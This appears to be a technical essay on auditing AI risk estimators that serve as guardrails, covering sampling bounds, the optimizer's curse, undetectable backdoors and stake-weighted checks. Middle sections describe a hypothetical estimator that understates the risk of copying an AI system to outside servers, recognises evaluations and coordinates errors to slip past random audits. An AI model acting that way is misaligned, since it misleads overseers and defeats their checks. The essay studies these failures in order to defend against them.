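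new error rate ≤ M × old error rate

Suppose the class of unusual chemicals grows from 0.01% of queries to 1%, perhaps because a chemical company becomes a customer. M is then 100, and the error rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. The auditor knew only that the old rate was below 0.3%, and so can now guarantee only that the new one is below 30%.

The 30% bound is much higher than necessary if the auditor knows which class grew. At worst, every answer in that class was wrong, and the class now adds 1% to the error rate. Errors on other queries add at most 0.29%, since the share of those queries has hardly changed. The new error rate is therefore at most 1.29%. It could reach 30% only if all the errors were in queries that became 100 times as common.

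An auditor who doesn't know about the class may not notice any change, because about 99% of the traffic looks as it did before. An auditor making a general comparison of old and new queries could easily dismiss the remaining 1% as noise.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts from the concern that inputs that cause very bad outputs may be extremely rare in testing but much more common later, especially if someone picks them on purpose. Wu and Hilton also point out that random samples can't distinguish between extremely small probabilities, such as 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰. The difference could matter if the queries change. If the inputs responsible became a million times as common, the first probability would rise to one in 10,000, while the second would still be negligible.

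Engineers met this problem earlier, in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is for software, and so no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

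### A planner that picks the lowest estimate

The mix of queries can change even if the outside world stays the same, because a system may use the estimates to decide which answers to rely on. Suppose a planner generates 1,000 plans, uses the estimator to predict how likely each is to cause harm, and carries out the one with the lowest estimate. Most plans have a risk between 0.5% and 5%, and their estimates are about right. But one estimate in 1,000 is far too low, giving 0.01% for a plan whose risk is 20%.

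The chance that at least one of the 1,000 plans has a severe underestimate is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. When this happens, a severely underestimated plan has the lowest estimate, so the planner picks it. A random audit of all the estimates would correctly find an error rate of about 0.1%, although 63% of the planner's decisions rely on a severe underestimate.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is a severe underestimate |
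|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The planner selects errors only because it picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and in this example the lowest estimates are wrong. The problem is less serious if some plans really are very safe. If nine other plans also have estimates of 0.01%, and theirs are correct, a planner that breaks ties at random picks the bad one a tenth of the time.

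When a planner chooses among N plans, a given kind of estimate can be at most N times as common among the chosen plans as among all plans (the previous subsection's rule with M = N). A planner with 1,000 options therefore needs an estimator that makes severe underestimates less than once in 100,000 estimates to guarantee that fewer than 1% of decisions rely on one. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 checks that find no such error, or more than a year at two minutes each. Auditing only the chosen plans would be much quicker, since five checks would find a severe underestimate 99% of the time.

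Decision analysts call a milder form of this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the best estimate will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is right on average. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average but gets 0.

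The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. For true values one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, corrected an error in their simulation and raised this figure to 0.54. The decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time in this case, so the estimates are useful for choosing even though the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

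Suppose a planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk from 1,000 plans. Every plan has a 1% risk of harm, and the estimator's errors in log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest estimate is on average 3.2 standard deviations too low, which typically puts it at about 0.2%, a fifth of the true risk. If the auditor tolerates log-odds gaps of up to 2, a random audit of 1,000 estimates finds no deviations 94% of the time, even though the planner underestimates the risk of its chosen plan on almost every decision.

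Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior before comparing the options. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a risk of 0.01% and is estimated correctly, while another one in 1,000 has a risk of 20% but is also estimated at 0.01%. A plan with that estimate is equally likely to be either kind, so its expected risk is about 10%, and the planner should prefer a plan with an estimate of 1%. But this correction depends on knowing how often severe underestimates occur. If they occur in 0.1% of plans, 1,000 random checks would find none 37% of the time, and an auditor might conclude that no correction was necessary.

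### Queries without an affordable reference

So far, every query had some chance of a check. If only a share c of queries have a reference computation that finishes in a reasonable time, and the error rate among them is at most e, the overall error rate is at most:

ce + (1 − c)

With c = 95% and e = 0.3%, that is 5.3%. Nearly all of it comes from the unchecked queries, and more checks on the others can't bring it below 5%.

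The estimator may do worse on the remaining 5%, because a query that is hard for the reference may be hard for the estimator too. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the teams never communicate and never make the same mistake.

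In the best-known experiment on whether versions of a program fail independently, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent.

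The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose 98% of queries are easy and 2% are hard. The estimator is wrong on 0.1% of easy queries and 30% of hard ones, and the reference computation fails to finish at the same rates. Within each group, the two kinds of failure are independent. The estimator's error rate is then 0.52% on queries where the reference finishes and 26% on those where it doesn't. An auditor who assumed the first rate applied to the unfinished checks would underestimate their error rate by a factor of about 50.

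The gap is even wider for claims in ordinary language, because the questions we can check are smaller and simpler than the ones that matter. We cannot determine how quickly the error rate rises with difficulty by checking only these simpler questions, however many we check.

Even real outcomes may be unavailable, because the system's own answer can prevent them. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car's monitor brakes and no crash follows, this doesn't show that braking was necessary. Checking that means reconstructing what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation, which has its own errors. A guardrail that blocks a plan creates the same problem. If it wrongly allows a plan, the outcome can be observed, but only after the harm has occurred.

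### How much reliability can testing prove?

In two 1993 papers, researchers examined how far testing alone could establish that software was safe enough for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a flight control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures on average. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

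They found one exception. Testing takes much less time if a system rarely receives inputs but engineers can run each test quickly. If the same flight control system received one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. But they warned that checking whether each answer is correct often takes far longer than running the program. If each test needed a two-minute reference computation, the expected test time would rise from 1.3 years to about 1,600 years.

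Less extreme targets can be feasible for an estimator that supports a few important decisions. Suppose an organization makes one such decision a month for ten years and wants a 99% chance that none of the 120 relies on a wrong answer. The error rate then has to be below about 0.008%. Showing this takes 36,000 checks with no errors, or 50 days of computing. The difficulty is finding 36,000 queries that resemble the 120 decisions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, but here most would have to be invented.

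Correcting errors as they turn up doesn't solve the problem either, because testing finds the common faults first. In one data set Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An auditor who retrains an estimator on the errors found so far should expect the same pattern, with the error rate falling quickly at first and the remaining errors being ones that random checks rarely reach.

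Littlewood and Strigini also put the limits of a clean record in a simple form. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, t hours without a failure give only an even chance of surviving another t hours. The chance of surviving a further u hours is:

t/(t + u)

The same formula applies to random checks. After 1,000 checks that find no errors, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 answers contain no error, and about a 0.1% chance that the next million contain none.

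According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while another part notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor with good reason to trust a system before testing it needs less evidence from the tests, but it is hard to state that trust without exaggerating it. A full prior has to assign a probability to every possible error rate, and when the tests find few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor made up.

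Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is at most some target ε. Many priors are compatible with that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favorable conclusion. For n clean checks and a claim that the error rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, the worst prior puts all the confidence θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence in the claim after the checks is then:

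θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%, and the developers aimed for 0.01%. The number of clean checks depends on how confident the auditor was beforehand that they had succeeded:

| Prior confidence that the error rate is at most 0.01% | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 215 |

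Without a prior, the zero-failure formula requires 2,995 checks for 95% confidence, which is not a 95% probability that the estimator is good. A weak prior doesn't reduce that number, but a strong one replaces most of the testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make testing self-driving cars feasible if assessors already have fairly high confidence in the cars.

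Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain unattainable. If both error rates in the example are a thousand times lower, an auditor with 90% prior confidence needs about 830,000 clean checks, which take just over three years of computing instead of eleven.

The prior confidence also needs support. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on separate safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because these can be simple enough for conventional verification. A learned estimator has no such component. Passing calibration tests is weak support, because some networks in the previous section passed them and still gave badly wrong answers on real data. A record of earlier successes doesn't help much either. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, ten successes in ten earlier projects justify only 11/12, or 92%, confidence that the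 next will succeed, and only if all the projects are alike.

Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred safety analyses from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants had to get the rest of their safety from separate mechanisms. An auditor can verify an error rate of one in 10,000 with about 30,000 checks that find no errors, or six weeks of computing, if the checks represent the situations where the guardrail has to work. A separate mechanism then has to stop the harmful actions that the guardrail lets through, which may be unusually hard for that mechanism to recognize too.

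## Does it matter whether the errors are accidental or coordinated?

Random checks catch accidental and deliberate errors equally well, provided that the answers can't depend on which queries the auditor will check. However, accidental errors occur where the network learned poorly, while a network that had picked up a goal during training could give wrong answers only where they serve that goal. If a harm required thousands of such answers, an audit would almost certainly find at least one of them, but it could easily miss the wrong answer if the harm required only one.

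### How an estimator could acquire a goal

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers score well, but it doesn't specify how the network computes them. A network that predicts human behavior may contain computation that resembles planning, since people plan. AI safety researchers use the term "inner optimizer" for a goal-seeking process that arises inside a trained network. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified, and warn that a system's stated outputs may not reveal it. They trace it in current language models to imitation of text by people, who have goals, and to training that rewards answers for their effect on human raters. They intend their Predictor to avoid both, but still consider the possibility of an inner optimizer that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers to safety-critical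 queries.

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. The network returns accurate probabilities for almost everything, but for actions that would copy an AI system to an outside server, it returns 0.5% when the posterior probability is 20%. If only one query in 100,000 concerns such an action, the network's average score barely changes. Either an inner optimizer or a shortage of training examples about servers could produce these wrong answers, so the answers alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

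### What random selection achieves

If the auditor draws queries at random from real traffic after the network has answered them, the network can't tell which answers will be checked and adjust them. With a fixed set of test questions, a network might recognize the questions, answer them correctly and misreport elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior to it.

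The Predictor design also makes the network stateless, so each answer depends only on the current query. It can't keep count of its wrong answers and stop giving them before an audit is likely to find one. But the guardrail may include a history of past queries in a new query, which would give the network some of that information.

Even when audits are random, the network can respond differently to the queries that matter, because a question about copying an AI system to a server looks different from one about the weather. If the network gives k wrong answers and the auditor checks a random fraction f of all answers, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, the same formula as for accidental errors.

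Auditing a random 1% of answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one error if 300 answers are wrong, and a 1% chance if only one is. Coordinating the errors doesn't change these chances, because the only randomness comes from the auditor's choice of which answers to check.

The auditor also has to find the error in time. If a plan needs 300 underestimates over several months and the auditor runs each check immediately, the auditor will catch the first one after about 100 underestimates on average. If all 300 occur in one afternoon and the checks run overnight, the auditor will find the problem only after the harm is done.

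A coordinated error may also look like an ordinary one. Suppose an estimator answers a million queries, makes accidental errors on 0.1% of them, and also underestimates the risk on 300 of the 10,000 queries with the highest stakes. A 1% audit finds about 10 accidental errors and 3 coordinated ones. An auditor who expected 10 errors would not be alarmed by 13, since accidents alone produce at least that many 21% of the time. But only about 100 of the checks fall on high-stakes queries, where accidents would cause 0.1 errors on average. The chance of three or more accidental errors there is about 1 in 6,500. An auditor who records the stakes of each checked query can see this pattern, although it doesn't show whether the cause is a goal or a poorly learned topic.

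### The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through coordinated errors. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human control, and compare its log-odds when the Predictor answers queries behind its guardrail with its log-odds when the Predictor never answers. The Predictor counts as dangerous if answering raises the log-odds by more than a limit, A_safe. For example, if answering raises the probability of H from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by 2.3, which exceeds an A_safe of 1. Both probabilities come from the exact posterior, so whether the Predictor counts as dangerous doesn't depend on its own estimates.

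The argument has three steps. Serious harm is hard to cause, so it takes either many underestimates of risk that fit together or very large ones. Among Predictors with about the same training loss, very few make the combination of errors needed to cause such harm. Training doesn't favor those few, because the training signal doesn't depend on what happens after the system releases an answer.

To turn this into a theorem, the paper groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which is zero only for the exact posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization, before training has changed the weights. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. At every step of training:

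probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at initialization, and training raises that share by at most a factor of 1,000. Then at most one in a million is dangerous in each band after training. Training also moves Predictors between bands, but an average of shares that are all at most one in a million is also at most one in a million.

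The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If it were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. The conclusion therefore depends on claims about the size of the two factors, and the paper supports those with informal arguments:

| Claim | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The bound follows if C_bad limits the increase in every band | Proved |
| The exact posterior has no preference between futures that the prior treats alike | Proved |
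| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band (small R_shell) | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
| Training doesn't concentrate on them (small C_bad) | Argued from the lack of a signal that would reward it |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk below A_safe | Assumed |

Readers who reject the claim about C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result in the paper's appendix. If the Predictor converges to the exact posterior, and a guardrail using that posterior is safe, then the system becomes safe in the limit. That result doesn't cover any Predictor after a finite amount of training.

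Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. R_shell is especially hard to measure at low losses, because networks with random weights almost never have a low loss.

### Where the rarity comes from

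The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot might need 100 harmful replies per user to severely harm 100 healthy users through gradual influence, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this number only for scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

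An appendix gives a geometric version, which treats a Predictor's deviations from the posterior as a direction in a space with about one dimension per query. If all directions are equally likely, m harm-relevant dimensions out of d contain, on average, a share m/d of the total squared deviation. With 100 such dimensions out of 10,000, the average is 1%. If a Predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 5%, the appendix's formula puts the probability of a dangerous Predictor below 10⁻⁸⁹.

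The full bound for a band allows for complications:

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ)

dΨ measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is, and in the example it is about 206. N is the number of patterns that would cause the harm. K_μ accounts for an initialization that favors such patterns, and K accounts for training that favors them. Because all these terms are exponents, the bound becomes useless if N, K_μ and K add up to about 206.

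Training could favor dangerous Predictors by accident. It tends to settle in certain regions of weight space, such as those where the loss changes little when the weights change, and dangerous Predictors might be common there. The authors propose testing whether gradients, curvature or the state of the training algorithm can predict which of several networks with similar losses are dangerous. They also warn that Ψ can collapse if harm-relevant errors barely affect the loss, since a network can then make many of them and still reach a given loss.

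### When one error is enough

A single wrong answer barely changes the loss. Suppose safety-relevant queries get 10% of the weight in training, spread evenly over a million queries. An estimate of 0.1% where the posterior is 5.1% raises the expected logarithmic penalty on that query by 0.15, which adds 0.000000015 to the loss. Ten thousand such errors add 0.00015, so a single decisive mistake would hardly show even in a loss measured precisely enough to reveal the chatbot guardrail's failure.

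The geometric argument is also weaker when only one dimension matters. If all directions are equally likely, the deviation on any one query roughly follows a bell curve. About 2% of Predictors then underestimate that query by at least twice the typical deviation, and fewer than one in 10²² by at least ten times. The paper's phrase "or very large" relies on this second case. But a network's errors on a small, poorly learned class of queries can be far larger than its typical error, so a bell curve describes them poorly.

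The theorem still applies to a Predictor with one decisive error, because its definition of "dangerous" doesn't require errors to be coordinated. But R_shell may no longer be small. If there are 500 queries on which a single underestimate would cause the harm, and 1% of Predictors make each error, independently of the others, then 99.3% of Predictors make at least one.

Accidental errors can be coordinated too. A Predictor that lacks the theory that gradual influence harms people would misjudge all 10,000 chatbot replies for the same reason. If one Predictor in 10,000 lacks it, R_shell is about 10⁻⁴, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

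| How the harm arises | Share of Predictors that fail this way | Chance that a 1% audit finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent errors | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 errors from one missing theory | 0.01% | Almost 100% |
| One error on one decisive query | 1% | 1% |
| At least one error on 500 decisive queries | 99.3% | 5% |

The table assumes that each query comes up once and that the reference has not missed the same theory. A random audit therefore helps most where many errors share a cause, and adds very little where one error is enough to cause harm. The figure that assumes independent errors is most misleading where errors share a cause.

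The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover several of the most likely sources of a single decisive error. It leaves out accidental, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computation, as well as misuse and adversarial queries, which people design to make the Predictor fail. In the toxin example from LawZero, one estimate of 1.2% instead of 30% would be enough to release the answer, even without an inner optimizer. Someone who could rephrase the question until the estimate fell could also cause such an error deliberately.

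### Harm without any deviation

A guardrail can also let harm through when every estimate is correct. The threshold α applies to each answer separately, while A_safe applies to everything the system does. Suppose α is 0.5, and each of ten answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.4. The guardrail releases all ten. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 4 and a risk of 0.1% becomes about 5%. An audit would not detect this, because each estimate matches the reference. The paper's argument therefore also requires the assumption that a guardrail with the exact posterior would be safe overall.

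Predictions that influence their own outcomes create another problem. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and its chance of moving right equals the probability the Predictor announces, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any announcement between those limits is therefore correct once made. If the Predictor announced 75% whenever the point was left of some target, 25% whenever it was right of it and 50% at the target, the point would spend 78% of its time within one step of the target. A reference that accounted for the effect of each announcement would match all of them.

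The paper addresses this with a symmetry condition called consequence-invariance. If two futures differ only in ways that the prior treats as equally likely, training must not favor a Predictor that brings about one over a Predictor that brings about the other. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so a Predictor with this symmetry can't steer toward a point five steps to the right without steering equally toward the point five steps to the left. It could still steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The condition is also hard to verify from a network's answers, and because it applies to the training process, an imperfect Predictor can violate it at any stage.

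When giving any one of several answers would cause that answer to be true, the surrounding software has to choose between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. Auditing those rules is a separate task from checking the Predictor's probabilities.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers how someone could design a network to hide errors. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when the input contains a secret pattern. It could then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as changing the requested amount by a few cents. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the bank's random spot-checks would miss wrong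 decisions on such rare inputs.

One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered network tests whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its decision if it is. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original networks differ.

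A different backdoor construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas the weights of a typical trained network follow no known formula.

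Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. The weights of altered and unaltered networks then have almost the same distribution, so no test of the weights can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computation. Whoever holds the secret can take any input and find a very different one with nearly the same output, which could hide a dangerous input from a detector. The evidence is weaker for more typical modern networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor that resisted existing defenses in experiments, but does not prove that the backdoor is fully undetectable to someone who can see the weights.

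An audit of real traffic can still catch someone using a backdoor. The cryptography hides which inputs trigger the backdoor, but the audit can detect the resulting wrong decisions by comparing them with an independent reference. If the bank has a slow but reliable way to reassess applications, and uses it on a random 1% of them, each fraudulent application has a 1% chance of being caught. After 300 fraudulent applications, there is a 95% chance that the bank has caught at least one.

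These constructions show that no general inspection method can be relied on to find hidden errors, but they all need a malicious trainer, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce such errors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds a limit on what an attacker can hide by mislabeling training examples. If a training procedure can learn the secret pattern from the labels, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender could both learn a simple secret, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one.

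The defender still has to obtain the examples. If the attacker used 500 inputs that trigger the backdoor, and one query in 10,000 is such an input, collecting 500 through random checks takes about five million reference computations, or 19 years of computing at two minutes each.

### Spotting a backdoor on one particular input

Finding a backdoor somewhere in a network is harder than deciding whether one particular input triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the second task as a game:

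1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original yes-or-no function.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

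With unlimited computation, the defender can win by relearning the function. The defender collects the given function's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the given function's answer. This works because a small sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so the new function behaves like the original.

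How well the defense works depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can assign every possible combination of answers. With a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 answers. A sample of that size has at most about a 20% chance of including an altered answer, and the defender wins the game more than 99.8% of the time. For a network with a VC dimension in the billions, ε would have to be far below one in a billion.

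The defense needs no reference computation, because the network supplies all the answers. But the theorem doesn't cover errors in the original function, and if a probability estimator's errors arose during training, it has no error-free original version to recover.

Computation is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. They also prove that if certain cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defense for general circuits of practical size. One of these tools scrambles programs so that two with identical behavior become indistinguishable. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender can succeed without learning the function. It only has to count the questions leading to the tree's answer, because a change that affects very few inputs has to sit unusually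 deep in the tree.

All these defenses require a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose it, hiding a backdoor would be too easy, and the authors show that in some cases the defender could then do no better than guess, even when the set of functions is very simple. A network that gives wrong estimates where accuracy matters most doesn't meet this condition, because the stakes determine which estimates are wrong.

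## Can the checks be aimed at the queries that matter most?

An auditor can aim the checks at important queries if someone can identify them. Suppose an estimator answers a million queries, 100 of which inform irreversible decisions, and the auditor can run the reference computation 1,000 times. Under uniform random sampling, each of those 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of being checked, and there is about a 90% chance that the audit includes none of them.

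The auditor could instead check all 100 and use the other 900 runs to check a random sample of the rest. If no check finds an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among the rest is 0.33%, compared with 0.30% for 1,000 uniform checks. The reference answers can also replace the estimates in the 100 decisions, so the estimator's errors no longer affect them.

Statisticians call this stratified sampling, because the auditor divides the queries into groups, or strata, and samples each group at its own rate. It takes little computation here because the important group is small. If 10,000 queries were important, the auditor could check 500 of them and 500 of the rest. If the checks found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.6% for each group, which still allows about 60 wrong answers to important queries.

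### Sampling in proportion to stake

Stakes usually vary more than a division into "important" and "other" can capture. Let the million queries have these stakes:

| Number of queries | Stake of each | Total stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $100 million |
| 9,900 | $500 | $4.95 million |
| 990,000 | $5 | $4.95 million |

Financial auditors do this with monetary-unit sampling. They draw individual dollars from the accounts at random and examine the invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $500 invoice is 100 times as likely to come up as a $5 one. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the general version, which samples each item with probability proportional to the largest error it could contain.

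To apply this to an estimator, the auditor draws each query with probability equal to its stake divided by the total stake, S. If wrong answers account for a share w of S, each draw has probability w of finding one. The rule of three therefore applies to dollars instead of queries. If n draws find no wrong answers, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that wrong answers account for at most about 3/n of the total stake.

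A query with a stake above S/n would come up more than once on average, so it is simpler to check it once and leave it out of the draw. In the example, S/n is about $110,000. The auditor therefore checks the 100 irreversible decisions outright and uses the other 900 runs on the remaining $9.9 million. The table shows what each plan can rule out at 95% confidence if all its checks are clean:

| Plan | Most wrong answers possible | Most stake that could rest on them |
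|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uniform checks | 3,000 | $101 million |
| All 100, plus 900 uniform checks | 3,300 | $1.7 million |
| All 100, plus 900 in proportion to stake | 6,600 | $33,000 |

For the two plans with uniform checks, the last column assumes the worst case, where the wrong answers are on the unchecked queries with the highest stakes. Sampling in proportion to stake gives by far the best bound on losses but the weakest bound on the number of errors, because only half of its 900 draws go to the 9,900 queries worth $500 each.

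*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares this with an audit that gives complete certainty. For that, the auditor should check the items from largest to smallest until the unexamined remainder is small enough. Reducing the remainder to $33,000 this way would take more than 993,000 checks.

Shekhar and colleagues also extend the betting method from the section on sample sizes to weighted draws, so an auditor can stop at any time. In their simulations, sampling transactions in proportion to their value produced narrower intervals than uniform sampling. The advantage was greatest when a few transactions held most of the money, and uniform sampling did nearly as well when the values were more alike.

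### Correcting for unequal chances

If some queries are more likely to be checked than others, the raw share of checks that find errors is a misleading estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose the auditor checks all 100 important queries and finds two errors, and checks 900 of the others and finds one. The raw error rate is three in 1,000, or 0.3%. But this counts every check equally, even though each of the 900 represents about 1,111 queries and each of the 100 represents only itself.

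The correction is to divide each error by the probability that its query was checked. Let dᵢ be 1 if the estimator deviates on query i and 0 if it doesn't, let πᵢ be the probability that the audit includes that query, and let N be the number of queries. Then:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ dᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the checked queries

Query i appears in this sum with probability πᵢ and contributes dᵢ/πᵢ when it does, so it contributes dᵢ on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as every πᵢ is above zero. In the example, the estimate is (2 + 1,111)/1,000,000, or 0.11%.

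The estimate is unbiased but may still be imprecise. One more error among the 900 would double it to 0.22%, while one more among the 100 would hardly change it.

To estimate the total stake on wrong answers, the auditor multiplies each error by its query's stake before dividing. With 900 draws in proportion to stake, every error then adds the same amount to the estimate, $9.9 million/900 = $11,000, whether the query was worth $5 or $500. The Clopper–Pearson bound also applies, and one error in 900 draws gives a 95% upper bound of about $52,000.

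No weighting can correct for a query that had no chance of being checked. If the auditor gives some queries a stake of zero, the estimator could be wrong on all of them without affecting the audit's result.

### Cheap predictions of error

The auditor may also have a warning sign that takes little compute and indicates where the estimator is likely to be wrong, such as the distance from the training data that Li and colleagues use to screen datasets. Suppose the sign flags 5% of queries, and the estimator is wrong on 30% of those and 0.53% of the rest, or 2% overall.

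Prediction-powered inference uses such predictions without relying on them to be right. If g is the predicted probability of an error on a query, the estimate is:

average of g over all million queries + average of (d − g) over the random checks

The second average corrects any bias in the first. Good predictions make d − g vary less than d, so fewer checks give the same precision. In the example, about 790 checks with predictions are as precise as 1,000 without them.

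The saving is larger if the predictions also determine where to check. The best plan in this example spends a quarter of the checks on the flagged 5% of queries and needs only about 430 in total. More generally, if query i has stake sᵢ and a predicted error probability of gᵢ, the most precise estimate of the stake on wrong answers comes from drawing queries in proportion to:

sᵢ × √gᵢ

The square root keeps the auditor from relying too heavily on the predictions. A query with a predicted error probability of 1% gets a tenth as many checks as one with the same stake and a predicted probability of 100%. Without the square root, it would get a hundredth as many.

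These savings apply to the error-rate estimate, not to the zero-failure bound. If 750 checks on unflagged queries find no errors, the error rate among those queries could still be as high as 0.40%, however confident the predictions are.

*Active Testing* (2021) introduced this kind of selection for evaluating machine learning models and warned that it biases the result unless the estimator corrects for it. Uniform sampling is also unbiased, so any advantage of the corrected estimator must come from lower variance, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Lower variance depends on a good rule for choosing test cases.

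*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines aimed checks with the correction based on predictions. The method subtracts a multiple λ of the centred prediction from each measured loss. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance roughly in half. A λ that is too large can make the estimate worse than no correction. The paper recommends a λ of 1 if the predictions are very good and 0.5 if the auditor is less sure.

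Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. It generally estimated a model's average loss more accurately than uniform sampling did, except on one image dataset, where setting λ to 1 gave no clear improvement. Ordinary active testing, which aims the checks but doesn't subtract predictions, did worse than uniform sampling on both image datasets. The researchers think this was because the model that chose the test cases predicted the losses poorly.

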